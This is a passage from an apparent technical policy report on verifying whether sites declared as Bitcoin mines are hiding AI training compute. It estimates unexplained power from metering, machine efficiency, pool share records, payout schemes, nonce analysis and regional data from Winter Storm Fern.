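7,700 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 50% of full speed, which Baker and colleagues consider common, the total would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at its release in 2023, took about the same amount. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The most powerful models of 2026 take much more than GPT-4 did, but 10 MW is still enough to matter under an agreement with a limit near the EU's threshold.

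Newer chips do somewhat more computation with the same power. IREN's August 2025 update estimates that 10 MW of computer load at Prince George could run more than 4,500 Nvidia GB300s. The update assumes that cooling and other equipment add 10% to the power use at IREN's Canadian sites, so 10 MW of unexplained power could run about 4,100 of them. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% of that speed for 90 days, they would do about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a third more than the H100s. Training partly with 8-bit numbers could raise the total for either chip, because both can process them about twice as fast.

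The table shows how the result for the 100 MW site depends on its machines' efficiency. It uses the difficulty from 27 November 2026 and leaves out fees. The last two columns assume that the operator can prove 4.76 EH/s.

| Machine efficiency | Hashrate if all 100 MW goes to mining | Bitcoin per day | Site power needed for 4.76 EH/s | Unexplained power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 J/TH | 6.35 EH/s | 2.75 | 75 MW | 25 MW |
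| 17.5 J/TH (Antminer S21) | 5.44 EH/s | 2.36 | 87.5 MW | 12.5 MW |
| 18 J/TH | 5.29 EH/s | 2.29 | 90 MW | 10 MW |
| 20 J/TH | 4.76 EH/s | 2.06 | 100 MW | none |
| 22 J/TH | 4.33 EH/s | 1.88 | 110 MW | impossible |
| 30 J/TH | 3.17 EH/s | 1.38 | 150 MW | impossible |

At this site, each additional joule per terahash that the machines use raises the estimated mining load by 5 MW. A verifier who knows only the site's power and hashrate can't distinguish a mine whose machines use 20 joules per terahash from one whose machines use 15 and leave 25 MW spare, enough for 19,000 H100s.

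If an inspector finds only machines that use 22 joules per terahash, a hashrate of 4.76 EH/s would need more electricity than the site uses. In that case, the operator may have overstated its hashrate, or some of the hashes may come from another site.

A small amount of unexplained power can also support a large computation if it continues long enough. With H100s running at 35% of full speed, each megawatt-hour supports about 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs roughly 10,400 MWh. That is 4.8 MW for 90 days or 1.2 MW for a year. The year-long run would use only 1.2% of the example site's electricity and about 900 H100s. That is fewer than the thousands in Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use, so an agreement that adopted their definition might not cover the run.

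### Where the errors come from

The biggest error usually comes from the machines' efficiency. An Antminer S19 Pro from 2020 uses about 29.5 J/TH, nearly twice as much as the average machine in IREN's 2025 fleet. A verifier can't safely assume that miners will shut off such old machines when bitcoin is cheap. According to Asianet Newsable, CoinShares found that Core Scientific's mining was losing money in the second quarter of 2026. Core Scientific's managers said they were running the remaining machines only to offset its power contract obligations while they converted the sites.

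Many mines run several models of machine, and a simple average of the models' efficiencies misstates the efficiency of the whole site. Suppose a site has 10,000 Antminer S21s, which draw 35 MW and produce 2 EH/s, and 10,000 S19 Pros, which draw 32.5 MW and produce 1.1 EH/s. The site's efficiency is its total power divided by its total hashrate, or 21.8 J/TH. Averaging the two models' efficiencies, 17.5 and 29.5 J/TH, gives 23.5 J/TH, which overstates the site's power use by about 5 MW, enough for almost 4,000 H100s.

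The fleet's average efficiency can also change during the day. As the electricity price rises, older machines become unprofitable first, so a miner may switch them off and keep the more efficient ones running. Applying the whole fleet's efficiency to those hours would overstate how much electricity went to mining.

Even machines of the same model can differ in efficiency, because operators can change how fast the chips run. Slower chips can work at a lower voltage, and the energy a chip uses per calculation is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage by 5% cuts the energy per hash by almost 10%, since 0.95² is about 0.90. This could take a machine from 20 joules per terahash to about 18. The real saving is usually a little smaller because the fans still need power. Running the chips faster raises the energy per hash.

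Heat and age can add a few percent to the electricity a machine uses per hash. Manufacturers usually quote efficiency at a moderate air temperature, often 25 °C, while a Texas mine in August may be much hotter. Hot chips leak more current, and their fans work harder. As machines age, dust can block their cooling, and some chips may begin to return wrong answers, which use electricity without earning anything. A machine that fails completely affects the calculation less, because it stops using power and producing hashes at the same time.

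The verifier also needs to know where the meter is. A meter on the high-voltage side of a substation includes transformer and cable losses that a meter in the hall does not. These losses may be only 1–2%, but 1% of a 500 MW site is 5 MW. Cooling needs change with the weather, so an annual average could be misleading for a single hot week.

Luck adds another error if a site mines alone and the verifier estimates its load from the coins it earned. At November's difficulty, the example site should find about 59 blocks in 90 days, but the actual number typically differs by almost 8, or 13%, by chance. This alone could put the load estimate off by about 13 MW. BTC Mining Markets describes pay-per-share, a method in which a pool pays each miner its expected earnings. Between halvings, the payment for each unit of hashrate then depends only on the difficulty, so luck doesn't affect it.

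### How inspecting the machines narrows the range

An inspector who counts the machines and reads their labels can rule out most of the efficiencies in the table. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from settings, temperature and wear. The inspector can reduce it by metering the power of a random sample of machines and comparing the electricity each uses with the hashes it produces. If machines of one model vary by about 5%, a sample of 100 gives their average efficiency to within about 0.5%.

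An even better test would cover a whole hall. The verifier would record the hall's electricity use for several hours and count the shares its machines produce over the same time. Dividing the energy by the number of hashes those shares represent gives the hall's actual efficiency, including the effects of age and heat. Repeating the test in summer and winter would show how much the weather matters.

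The next table gives rough, illustrative values for the improvement at the 100 MW site. They assume a meter accurate to 0.5%, a hashrate known to 1% and independent errors. Before the inspection, the verifier has the operator's list of models and assumes a typical error of 5% in their efficiency. After it, the verifier has tested the machines and metered the cooling equipment separately.

| Source of error | Before inspection | After inspection |
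|---|---|---|
| Main electricity meter | 0.5 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Cooling and other equipment | 1.9 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Machine efficiency | 5 MW | 1 MW |
| Verified hashrate | 1 MW | 1 MW |
| Combined typical error | 5.5 MW | 1.6 MW |

The errors are independent and partly cancel, so the combined figure is the square root of the sum of their squares. Before the inspection, 10 MW of unexplained power is less than twice the typical error, so the verifier should investigate but has only weak evidence against the operator. After the inspection, it is more than six times the typical error, which is too large to plausibly blame on bad luck.

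The remaining 1.6 MW could still run about 1,200 H100s. At a 500 MW site, the same percentage errors would leave almost 8 MW uncertain, enough for about 6,000 H100s, even if everyone reported honestly. Separate meters for each hall would let the verifier concentrate on the halls where the hashes and electricity don't match.

Efficiency can change after the inspector leaves, and a determined operator could distort a single test. Repeated tests and continuous records from each hall are more reliable. They would also detect legitimate changes, such as new machines, that make the old efficiency figure wrong.

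### Compute accounting at a mixed site

This calculation is a form of compute accounting. For an AI data centre, Scher and Thiergart would start from the operator's records of what its chips did and count any computing the records don't account for in chip-hours. At the example site, 10 MW of unexplained power for 90 days is enough for about 17 million H100-hours. This is an upper limit, because the electricity might have gone to faulty fans or an inefficient transformer. Those explanations become much more likely if the inspector has visited every hall and found no AI chips.

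Baker and colleagues separate the problem of checking known AI data centres from that of finding hidden ones. A false mining claim combines the two. The site's location is known, and its power use may be too, but nobody has counted its AI chips because it is supposed to be a mine. Compute accounting can add such a site to the known AI data centres, where a verifier can ask for access and check what the chips are doing.

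One proposed layer of verification uses sensors such as power meters to check whether the declared AI work adds up to the expected total. The proposal lists predicting the power use and best achievable speed of a given AI workload as an unsolved problem. Mining is much easier to predict because a machine repeats the same calculation and uses about the same energy each time, as long as its settings and temperature stay the same. At a converted mine, the AI hall is therefore likely to be the difficult part to check.

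The first hall that IREN built for Microsoft at Childress has 50 MW of computers. If cooling adds 10%, as IREN assumes for its Canadian sites, the hall needs 55 MW at full load. Epoch AI's rule for peak demand gives 70 MW. The 15 MW difference could run more than 11,000 H100s, so a verifier who subtracts an estimate of the hall's load might miss a large cluster or infer one that doesn't exist.

A separate meter for the hall would remove most of this uncertainty. It would also show the hall's daily electricity use, which may be far below its contracted capacity while the tenant is still installing chips. A verifier who relied on the contracted figure during that time would attribute electricity to the tenant that it never used. Even with an accurate reading, the verifier would have to check the tenant's declaration, since declared hosting could include a forbidden training run.

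IREN's August 2025 update gives the capacity and installed hashrate of each site, which is enough for a simple version of the calculation. The table applies the company's estimate of 15.3 MW per EH/s to all four sites.

| Site | Operating capacity | Installed hashrate | Estimated power for mining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childress | 650 MW | 40.7 EH/s | 623 MW | 27 MW |
| Mackenzie | 80 MW | 5.2 EH/s | 80 MW | about 0 MW |
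| Prince George | 50 MW | 2.5 EH/s | 38 MW | 12 MW |
| Canal Flats | 30 MW | 1.6 EH/s | 24 MW | 6 MW |

As a share of capacity, the gap is largest at Prince George, where IREN had begun to replace ASICs with GPUs. The company then had about 1,900 GPUs, apparently all at that site. At 1.3 kW each, they would need about 2.5 MW, leaving 9 MW of the gap unexplained. Either mining machines averaging about 18.6 J/TH or halls left empty during the conversion would be enough to explain the rest. The calculation correctly identifies the site with GPUs, but the uncertainty about the site's mining machines is larger than the GPUs' power use.

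The 27 MW gap at Childress is harder to interpret. It is only 4% of the site's capacity, and machines slightly less efficient than the company's average could account for it. The figures are also capacities rather than meter readings, so some of the power may have gone unused. A verifier with meter readings could immediately check whether it did.

Readings from before and after a conversion would be especially useful. When IREN removed mining machines before installing its GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, its costs fell by $25.9 million from the previous quarter, mainly because it spent less on electricity. If a site's hashrate fell but its electricity use didn't, the verifier would need to find out what had replaced the mining machines.

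The company's efficiency estimate also changes the calculation of how much electricity those removals freed. IREN's hashrate fell by about 12 EH/s between the spring and summer quarters of 2026. That would free about 240 MW at 20 J/TH (20 MW per EH/s), but only about 184 MW at 15.3 MW per EH/s. The difference of about 56 MW is larger than the computer load of one of Microsoft's halls. Neither total is certain, because the machines IREN removed may not have been typical of its fleet.

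Errors can become more serious when a verifier assesses several sites together, as may be necessary if a training run is spread across them. If a verifier checks ten 100 MW mines, each with a typical error of 5 MW, independent errors partly cancel and leave the total uncertain by about 16 MW. But if the verifier has used the same wrong efficiency for every site, the errors add up to 50 MW, enough to power 38,000 H100s. Testing the machines separately at each mine is therefore worth the extra work, even when all ten operators report owning the same model of machine.

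## Linking hashrate to an operator through blocks, pools and payouts

The formula for unexplained power starts from a verified hashrate, so a verifier can't accept the operator's figure without checking it. The blockchain is public, but it mostly identifies pools. Evidence about a single miner is usually in private records kept by the pool, the miner and the companies that handle the miner's coins.

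### What a block reveals about its miner

Every block begins with a coinbase transaction, which pays out the new coins and the fees. The transaction has room for free text, where most pools put a tag, such as F2Pool's "/F2Pool/". It also includes the address that receives the coins. Anyone can see what an address receives and spends, but not who owns it.

A coinbase tag identifies the pool because the pool prepares the block, while its customers only search for a hash that completes it. The tag doesn't identify any of these customers, and a large pool may have thousands.

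Tags can also be wrong. Helmy (2020), in *The Signal and the Nonce Redux*, called them "voluntary and falsifiable" but saw no reason to think miners were falsifying them on a large scale. The receiving address is better evidence, since a miner who enters somebody else's address gives away the coins. Romiti, Judmayer and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools*, therefore checked the address first and used the tag only when they didn't recognise the address. They could name the pool or miner for about 96% of the blocks from December 2017 to the end of 2018, but for far fewer earlier blocks.

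Even a genuine tag can be misleading. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) used tags to attribute 30% of the world's hashrate in April 2025 to Foundry and 19% to AntPool. But several smaller pools seem to pass on AntPool's work under their own names, and together with AntPool they probably had about 40% in 2023 and early 2024. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* points out that many of these "proxy pools" kept their own tags and addresses, so their blocks don't reveal the connection. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024) looked for proxy pools by comparing the unfinished blocks that different pools send to their miners. A verifier who wants a customer's records should therefore ask which company counted the customer's work.

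The tag is more useful when a company runs its own pool. MARA, a listed American miner, had a private pool with about 5% of the world's hashrate in April 2025. A block with MARA's tag can be traced to the company, but not to a particular site.

### Estimating hashrate from the blocks found

A pool that finds 432 of a month's 4,320 blocks probably has about a tenth of the world's hashrate. Luck makes this estimate imprecise, especially for small miners. Rosenfeld's *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (2011) explains that the number of blocks a miner finds follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The typical error in the count is the square root of the expected number.

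A lone miner with 0.5% of the network should find about 22 blocks in 30 days, give or take 4.7. In about 19 months out of 20, it would find between 13 and 31. At the difficulty of late November 2026, 0.5% of the network is 5.2 EH/s, which takes 104 MW with machines that use 20 joules per terahash. An estimate of the miner's power use from one month's blocks would typically be off by 22%, or about 22 MW, which is enough for 17,000 H100s. A year of blocks would reduce the error to about 6% if the miner's share of the network stayed the same. Reducing it to 1% would take 10,000 blocks, or 38 years.

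Estimates for pools are noisy too. Braiins' *Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2021), an explainer from a pool operator, says its public dashboard uses the latest 720 blocks, or about five days. A pool with 5% of the network's hashrate should find 36 of them, give or take 6. A longer period reduces the noise but includes older blocks, so the estimate lags when the pool grows or shrinks. *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?* describes the same trade-off in estimates for the whole network.

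Estimating hashrate by timing a fixed number of blocks, instead of counting the blocks in a fixed period, gives a result that is too high on average. *Correcting the error in getnetworkhashrateps* (2025), a forum post about the estimate built into Bitcoin's standard software, gives the factor as *n* ÷ (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of blocks. The excess is nearly 5% for 22 blocks, but negligible for a month of the whole network's blocks.

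### Nonce analysis

The winning nonce in each block is public, and it can be a clue to the model of machine that found it. The nonce is a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and every value is equally likely to win when tried. If machines tried all the values equally often, winning nonces would be spread evenly across the range.

Some mining machine models try some nonces less often than others, probably as a side effect of how their chips divide the work. This barely slows the miner, because it can change the block's timestamp slightly and start on a new set of guesses. But blocks found by such a model will rarely have those nonces. If the model is popular, a plot of all winning nonces over time shows pale stripes.

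*The Signal and the Nonce* (2019), by the blockchain data company Coin Metrics, describes stripes in Bitcoin's nonces that began around block 400,000 and had no agreed explanation. Evidence from two other cryptocurrencies gave good reason to suspect that mining hardware caused them. Monero's developers changed its mining function three times to shut out specialised chips (ASICs). Mining difficulty fell each time, and two of the changes also ended a pattern in the nonces. In Ethereum, one bit of the nonce became zero much more often around July 2018, when Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, was due to deliver its first Ethereum ASIC.

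Helmy then linked Bitcoin's stripes to particular machines. The stripes became clear in late 2015, soon after Bitmain released the Antminer S7. They narrowed as the S9 replaced it in 2016, and faded when the S17 began to replace the S9. They were also clearer in blocks from pools that Bitmain owned or had invested in. The timing counted against the cause other researchers had suspected, AsicBoost, which reduces the work needed for each hash. The stripes were visible between August 2017, when one form of AsicBoost became impractical, and October 2018, when the first public software for the other form appeared. This made the hardware explanation more likely, although it still rested mainly on timing.

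Coin Metrics improved the method in 2023. *The Signal & the Nonce, Reimagined* (Helmy, Nuzzi and colleagues) used data from the machines themselves instead of inferring each model's pattern from its release date, then estimated each model's share of the network's hashrate. CoinDesk (2023) reported the results that June: 34.3% from the Antminer S19j Pro, 28.1% from the S19 and 13.7% from the S19 XP.

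Helmy and colleagues combined the shares with each model's efficiency and estimated that Bitcoin mining drew 13.4 GW in May 2023. Cambridge University's estimate was 15.9 GW. Coin Metrics was still publishing shares by model in 2025, presumably using a similar method. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, cites a Coin Metrics estimate that Antminer S21s had reached about 20% of the world's hashrate by October.

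Nonce analysis works for the whole network because miners find thousands of blocks a month. No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining* quotes the 2023 study's warning that the method is unreliable for models with little hashrate. MicroBT's M50 was too rare to detect that year.

A single site has an even smaller sample. If a model of mining machine never tries one-tenth of the nonces, an analyst can estimate how common the model is from how few winning nonces fall in that tenth. The typical error is up to 3 ÷ √(number of blocks). That is at most 4.6 percentage points for a month of the network's blocks, but it could be as much as 39 points for the 59 blocks that a 100 MW site might find in 90 days. The analyst would also have to know which of the pool's blocks came from that site.

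The network's average efficiency is a poor substitute for the efficiency of the site's own machines. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimates that the industry averaged 28.2 J/TH in June 2024. IREN's machines averaged 15 J/TH a year later. A verifier who used the industry figure for IREN would have overestimated its mining load by almost 90%.

### Turning shares into hashrate

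Pools can measure a customer's hashrate much more accurately than anyone can from the blockchain, because they receive shares all day. Shares follow the same rule as blocks, so each takes its own difficulty × 2^32 guesses on average. The customer's hashrate is therefore

hashrate = total difficulty of accepted shares × 2^32 ÷ seconds

Braiins adjusts the difficulty for each miner so that a share arrives every two or three seconds. An Antminer S21, which makes 200 trillion guesses a second, would need a share difficulty of about 116,400 to send one every 2.5 seconds. In a day it would send about 34,560 shares, and the formula gives

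34,560 × 116,400 × 2^32 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^14 guesses a second

After one day with one machine, the typical error from luck is 1 ÷ √34,560, or about 0.5%. For a site with 24,000 such machines, each sending its own shares, the error is less than 0.01%, far smaller than that of a typical electricity meter.

Pools count shares differently. Braiins counts one hash of difficulty 100 as 100 shares, while another pool may count it as one. A verifier should therefore ask for the total difficulty.

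Pools also don't credit some of the work that miners do. A share is stale if it arrives after another miner has found the block, and the pool may reject it even though the machine used electricity to produce it. Foundry excludes stale and rejected shares from its hashrate estimates. If these shares made up 1% of the work at a 100 MW site, the verifier would wrongly count about 1 MW as unexplained, so the pool's records should list them separately.

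The hashrate a machine displays is weaker evidence than the pool's figure. Foundry notes that most mining management software calculates hashrate from the chips' clock speed, so its figure may not match the pool's. Kano, a mining pool, warns that a customer could make a machine report a rate 1,000 times too high, whereas shares prove the work.

A verifier can also check that a share isn't older than claimed, because its input includes the hash of the previous block and the work couldn't have begun before that block existed. The input also depends on the coinbase transaction, which ties the work to a particular pool. But the 24,000 machines above would send about 830 million shares a day, and a pool has little reason to keep them all. A verifier who wants to test shares should ask the pool in advance to save a random sample.

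Saved shares might also make nonce analysis useful for a single site, because each share has its own nonce. A million shares would reduce the error in the earlier example from 39 percentage points to 0.3. Researchers would first need to test whether current machines leave nonce patterns clear enough to tell the models apart.

### Which payout scheme is easiest to audit

If a pool won't release its share records, a verifier can try to work out the operator's hashrate from the pool's payments to the operator. How well this works depends on the payout scheme.

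Under pay-per-share, where luck doesn't affect the payments, Rosenfeld gives the amount for each share of difficulty 1 as the block reward divided by the network difficulty, minus the pool's fee. The verifier can reverse the calculation:

hashrate = bitcoin paid × network difficulty × 2^32 ÷ (seconds × 3.125 × (1 − pool fee))

A site running at 4.76 EH/s would earn 2.06 bitcoin a day at late November's difficulty, or 2.02 after a 2% fee. A verifier who didn't know about the fee would underestimate the hashrate by 2%, and about 2 MW of a 100 MW site's electricity would seem to have been used for something other than mining.

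Under pay-per-last-N-shares, the pool pays only when it finds a block, and divides the reward among the most recent *N* shares. If *N* equals the average number of difficulty-1 shares the pool needs to find a block, then according to Rosenfeld about 37% of shares earn nothing, because the pool finds no block before *N* more shares arrive. Other shares earn more than once. The payments average out to the right amount, but a miner's monthly income still depends on the pool's luck.

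The table uses the payout schemes described by Cambridge Judge Business School. The errors include only the effect of luck, with the miner's hashrate held constant.

| Payout scheme | What the miner receives | Typical error over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-share | A fixed amount for each share, based on new coins | Almost none |
| Full pay-per-share | A fixed amount based on new coins and transaction fees | Almost none |
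| Pay-per-share plus | A fixed amount based on new coins, plus part of the transaction fees the pool earns | Almost none while fees are low |
| Pay-per-last-N-shares, in a pool with 10% of the network | Part of each block the pool finds | 5% |
| Pay-per-last-N-shares, in a pool with 1% of the network | Part of each block the pool finds | 15% |
| Mining alone with 0.5% of the network | The whole reward for each block it finds | 22% |

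A verifier can correct for a pool's luck if the pool discloses how much work all its customers did. Braiins defines luck as the expected number of shares needed to find a block, divided by the actual number. If a pool's luck was 110% over a month, its customers earned about 10% more than their work would normally bring, and dividing their payouts by 1.1 removes most of the error.

Timing is harder to correct. In a pool with 1% of the network, the *N* shares in Rosenfeld's example would take about 17 hours to arrive. A mine that shut down in the afternoon, when electricity was expensive, could still be paid then for shares it submitted that morning, so its payouts wouldn't match its hourly electricity use.

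Pay-per-share is therefore the best of these schemes for an audit, and full pay-per-share is nearly as good. *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025) says that the major pools mainly use pay-per-share, so a verifier will often have suitable payments to check. Records of the shares themselves are better than payments, because they don't depend on the fee and can show the hashrate hour by hour.

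Pay-per-share is risky for the pool, which must pay its customers even when it finds too few blocks. By Rosenfeld's formula, a pool with a 2% fee needs about 540 bitcoin in reserve to keep its chance of eventual bankruptcy below one in 1,000. That was about $33 million at the price on 19 November. Small pools may find this hard to afford, which could help explain why some rely on a larger pool. Bitcoin Magazine describes proxy mining as a business model. The risk also gives a pay-per-share pool a strong reason to check its customers' shares carefully, since it loses money if it credits work that nobody did.

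### Following a payout from the pool to the bank

A pool's coins usually pass through several addresses before they reach a miner. *Knowledge Discovery in Cryptocurrency Transactions* (2020), a survey of research on blockchain data, explains that a small pool can pay its members directly in the coinbase transaction. A pool with hundreds of members can't fit them all in that transaction, so it collects the coins at a holding address and pays the members later.

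Romiti and colleagues traced these payments at three of the largest pools for four weeks in early 2018. BTC.com used one address to receive its block rewards and another to pay about a thousand recipients at a time. AntPool often paid 100 recipients and sent the remaining coins to a new address, from which it made the next batch of payments. ViaBTC moved its coins in lots of exactly 10 bitcoin to about a dozen changing addresses, from which it paid its members.

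By following these patterns, they found payments worth 92% of the coins mined by BTC.com, 75% of ViaBTC's and 30% of AntPool's. The low figure for AntPool probably reflects their strict rule for recognising its payments. Pools change their payment patterns over time, so a verifier would have to work them out again today.

To find out who received the coins, Romiti and colleagues then grouped addresses whose coins were spent in the same transaction, because the same person or company probably controls them. They first removed a type of transaction that deliberately combines several people's payments. In each pool, 20 or fewer groups received over half of the coins they had traced, but they couldn't name the owners of the groups that received 67–74% of the coins.

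Most of the identified recipients of pool payouts were exchanges and wallet services, which hold coins for many customers. When a miner has its pool pay an exchange directly, the blockchain shows which exchange received the coins, but only the exchange knows whose account it credited. Some miners received coins from more than one pool, so a single pool's payments may not cover all of an operator's mining.

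Tracing is much easier if the operator discloses its payout addresses. A verifier can then add up the coins those addresses received and check whether the pool sent them. The operator can prove that it controls an address by using the address's secret key to sign a message the verifier chooses. If an exchange holds the key, the verifier needs a statement from the exchange instead.

Exchange and bank statements can show that the operator received the coins and sold them. But sales are a poor measure of recent mining, because a miner can hold coins for years. Riot's sales in 2026 came largely from its reserves, so its bank deposits would have led a verifier to greatly overestimate how much it was mining. The coins paid by the pool are a better measure.

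### What a verifier can see without help

A verifier can estimate a pool's total hashrate from the blockchain alone, but learning how much of it belongs to a particular operator nearly always requires cooperation.

| Evidence | Who can provide it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, tags and receiving addresses | Anyone with a copy of the blockchain | A pool's approximate hashrate, or that of a large company mining under its own name |
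| Winning nonces | Anyone with a copy of the blockchain | The approximate mix of machine models in the whole network |
| Payout addresses and signed messages | The operator | How many coins the operator received, and from which pool |
| Read-only access to a pool account | The operator | Recent hashrate and payouts, as the pool displays them |
| Signed statement and share records | The pool | Work credited to the account, the payout scheme, the fee and the customer's name |
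| Account statements | Exchange or bank | Who owned the account that received the coins or the money |

Read-only access lets the verifier view the operator's pool account without being able to move coins or change settings, and the operator can arrange it quickly and easily. The verifier should open the account on the pool's own website, because a screenshot or spreadsheet from the operator is easier to alter. The account may keep detailed figures for only a short time, so the verifier should save them regularly or ask the pool for older records.

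A signed statement from the pool is stronger, especially if the pool sends it directly to the verifier. It should give the total difficulty of accepted shares for each hour, and the stale and rejected work. The verifier can then compare these figures with the site's electricity meter readings and see whether the hashrate fell during the same shutdowns. The statement should also name the customer, because the person who opened the account may not own the machines.

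The verifier also has to consider whether the pool is independent. A company that runs its own pool is effectively vouching for itself, although anyone can count the blocks publicly attributed to the pool. A private pool with 5% of the network's hashrate should find about 216 blocks in 30 days, give or take 15. If a pool claiming that share repeatedly found only 150, its claimed hashrate would almost certainly be too high.

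This check is much weaker for a single customer of a large pool. A pool with 30% of the network should find about 1,300 blocks a month, give or take about 36. A customer with 0.5% of the network would account for about 22 of them, which is less than that normal variation, so the pool's blocks can't show whether the customer did the work. The verifier has to rely on the share records and on the pool's honesty.

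An operator whose mining claim is true has a good reason to disclose all its pool accounts, because the verifier can't explain the power used by mining it doesn't know about. The verifier should be more concerned about counting the same hashrate twice, which can happen when a company uses one pool account for several mines. A determined operator can also make genuine pool records misleading, so the records need support from checks at the site.

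### Production reports and private miners

Listed miners publish enough data to check their company-wide mining output. Miners worldwide should have earned about 41,400 new bitcoins in the 92 days of the third quarter of 2026. Riot mined 1,637, or about 4%, which implies an average hashrate of 36 EH/s if the network ran at roughly 920 EH/s. Machines that use 20 joules per terahash would need about 730 MW to sustain that rate, before cooling. A verifier could compare these estimates with Riot's reported hashrate, pool records and electricity bills.

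Revenue provides another check on the number of coins. IREN's 402 bitcoin brought in $28 million that quarter, or about $69,700 each, which is within 2% of the average price Riot reported for the same three months. Rounding and differences in when the two companies earned their coins could easily explain the gap.

The agreement is reassuring, but both of IREN's figures come from the company. Companies usually publish monthly production updates and quarterly results without a full audit, but an independent auditor examines the annual accounts. A verifier could ask what evidence the auditor obtained from the pool and whether it covered the whole year.

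These reports usually give the coins earned by the company as a whole, which limits the total hashrate it can claim for its sites. If a company earned enough coins for 36 EH/s but said that three mines each ran at 15 EH/s for the whole quarter, the claims would total 45 EH/s and at least one would be wrong. If the claims added up to 36 EH/s, the verifier would still need pool records for each mine to check how the company divided the total.

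Private miners generally don't have to publish their hashrate, coins, pool or payout addresses. This matters because the listed companies' combined 319 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026 was only about a third of the world's hashrate. Some private miners share information with researchers. They made up 59% of the 49 companies that completed Cambridge's 2024 survey, but about 20 participants chose not to be named.

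The survey also shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. Another 48 companies registered but didn't finish it, most often because of the time it took or the detail it required. The companies that finished it said 98.5% of their power capacity went to Bitcoin mining and less than 0.5% to high-performance computing, which includes AI. Cambridge checked that the companies were real and questioned unusual answers, but the companies supplied the figures themselves. The figures also date from June 2024, before most of the conversions to AI.

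For a private mine in a large pool, a verifier may therefore have no public production figure to compare with the operator's claim. The verifier could first ask for read-only access to the operator's pool account, then for records sent directly from the pool. If the operator refuses both, the verifier could estimate from metered electricity use how many coins the site should earn, but could not find out how many it received unless a court or regulator could compel the pool to disclose its records.

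## Does the mining happen at this site?

Pool records can show how much an operator mined, but not which building did the work.

### Why a hash has no location

The 80-byte header that a mining machine hashes has six parts: a version number, the previous block's hash, a summary of the new block's transactions, the time, the difficulty target and the nonce. None of them depends on where the machine is. If a miner moves a machine from Texas to Norway and keeps the same pool account, nothing in its hashes shows the move. A valid hash proves that someone did the work but not where, so the hashrate in an operator's account may come from another site.

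The pool may not know the location either. According to the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024), a pool usually doesn't check who new miners are. Many pools let customers label their machines by site, but the operator chooses the labels.

Company-wide figures can be accurate without showing whether a particular site is mining. Cango (2026), a listed miner with more than 40 sites on several continents, reported mining 496 bitcoin in January 2026 from an average of 37.02 EH/s. *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026), a monthly review from the mining services company Luxor, put that month's average earnings at 0.435 bitcoin a day per EH/s. At that rate, Cango should have earned about 499 bitcoin, within 1% of what it reported. But Cango's figures cover all its sites together, so the match would be just as close if one site had mined nothing.

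### Winter Storm Fern

From 23 to 26 January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought extreme cold to much of the United States. Electricity prices jumped, and miners switched off a large part of the country's hashrate within days. The shutdown makes it possible to compare hashrate and electricity use across whole regions.

Reports differed on how much hashrate the pools lost. On 24 January, TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 110+ EH/s to Ease Grid Strain During Arctic Blast* (2026) used live data to show that Foundry's pool had fallen from 340 to 242 EH/s since the day before. Luxor's pool had fallen from 45 to 26 EH/s. After the weekend, Blockspace (2026) reported that Foundry had fallen to 136 EH/s. Other reports gave a drop of nearly 200 EH/s, or a drop from 260 to 124 EH/s.

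Much of the disagreement probably comes from readings being taken at different times. More miners switched off after the first report, so later readings were lower. The 340 EH/s figure was Friday's peak, and a report that starts from 260 EH/s may use a first reading taken after some miners had already stopped. Averaging also changes the figure. CryptoSlate reported a three-day average of 185.9 EH/s for Foundry. A pool that ran at 340 EH/s for one day and 136 EH/s for two would average 204 EH/s without ever running at that rate.

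Estimates for the whole network varied too. Gizmodo (2026) cites a 31% fall, from just over 1,000 EH/s on Friday to 687 EH/s on Sunday. Blockspace gives about 8%, much less than Foundry alone reported losing. A seven-day average could explain the low figure, because it would show a drop of only about 9% three days into a 20% fall.

The Sunday figure of 687 EH/s may be low partly because of bad luck. Harper and colleagues estimate that the storm took about 200 EH/s offline. The remaining miners should then have found about 116 blocks in a day, give or take 11. The Sunday figure corresponds to only 98 blocks, which would be unlucky but not very rare.

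Bitcoin's difficulty is a slower but steadier record. It fell by 11.16% on 7 February. Hashrate Index (2026), Luxor's data service, reports that it rose by 14.73% on 19 February, to about 2% above its level before the storm. The lost hashrate had therefore returned within a month. This is consistent with miners switching off machines for the cold spell, but not with a wave of permanent conversions to AI.

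### What the storm showed about regions

After the storm, ERCOT (2026) estimated that cryptocurrency miners in Texas had cut their demand by about 4,100 MW. Allowing 5% for cooling, that much power supports about 195 EH/s on machines that use 20 joules per terahash. Harper and colleagues estimate about the same for the whole network, 200 EH/s.

The match is slightly closer than expected, because mines outside Texas also shut down. CleanSpark, for example, said it had cut its mining in East Tennessee. The Texan machines may have been less efficient than this calculation assumes. At 28.2 J/TH, the industry average that Cambridge estimated for 2024, the same megawatts would account for only 138 EH/s and leave about 60 EH/s for other states. The two estimates may also cover different hours. Even so, a large drop in Texan electricity use coincided with a roughly corresponding drop in hashrate,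 which is good evidence that most of those megawatts had been used for mining.

ERCOT estimated that data centres in Texas cut only about 170 MW. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026) gives no figures, but reports ERCOT's chairman as saying that some data centres had cut their power use voluntarily. A site that used less electricity that weekend was therefore probably, but not certainly, a mine.

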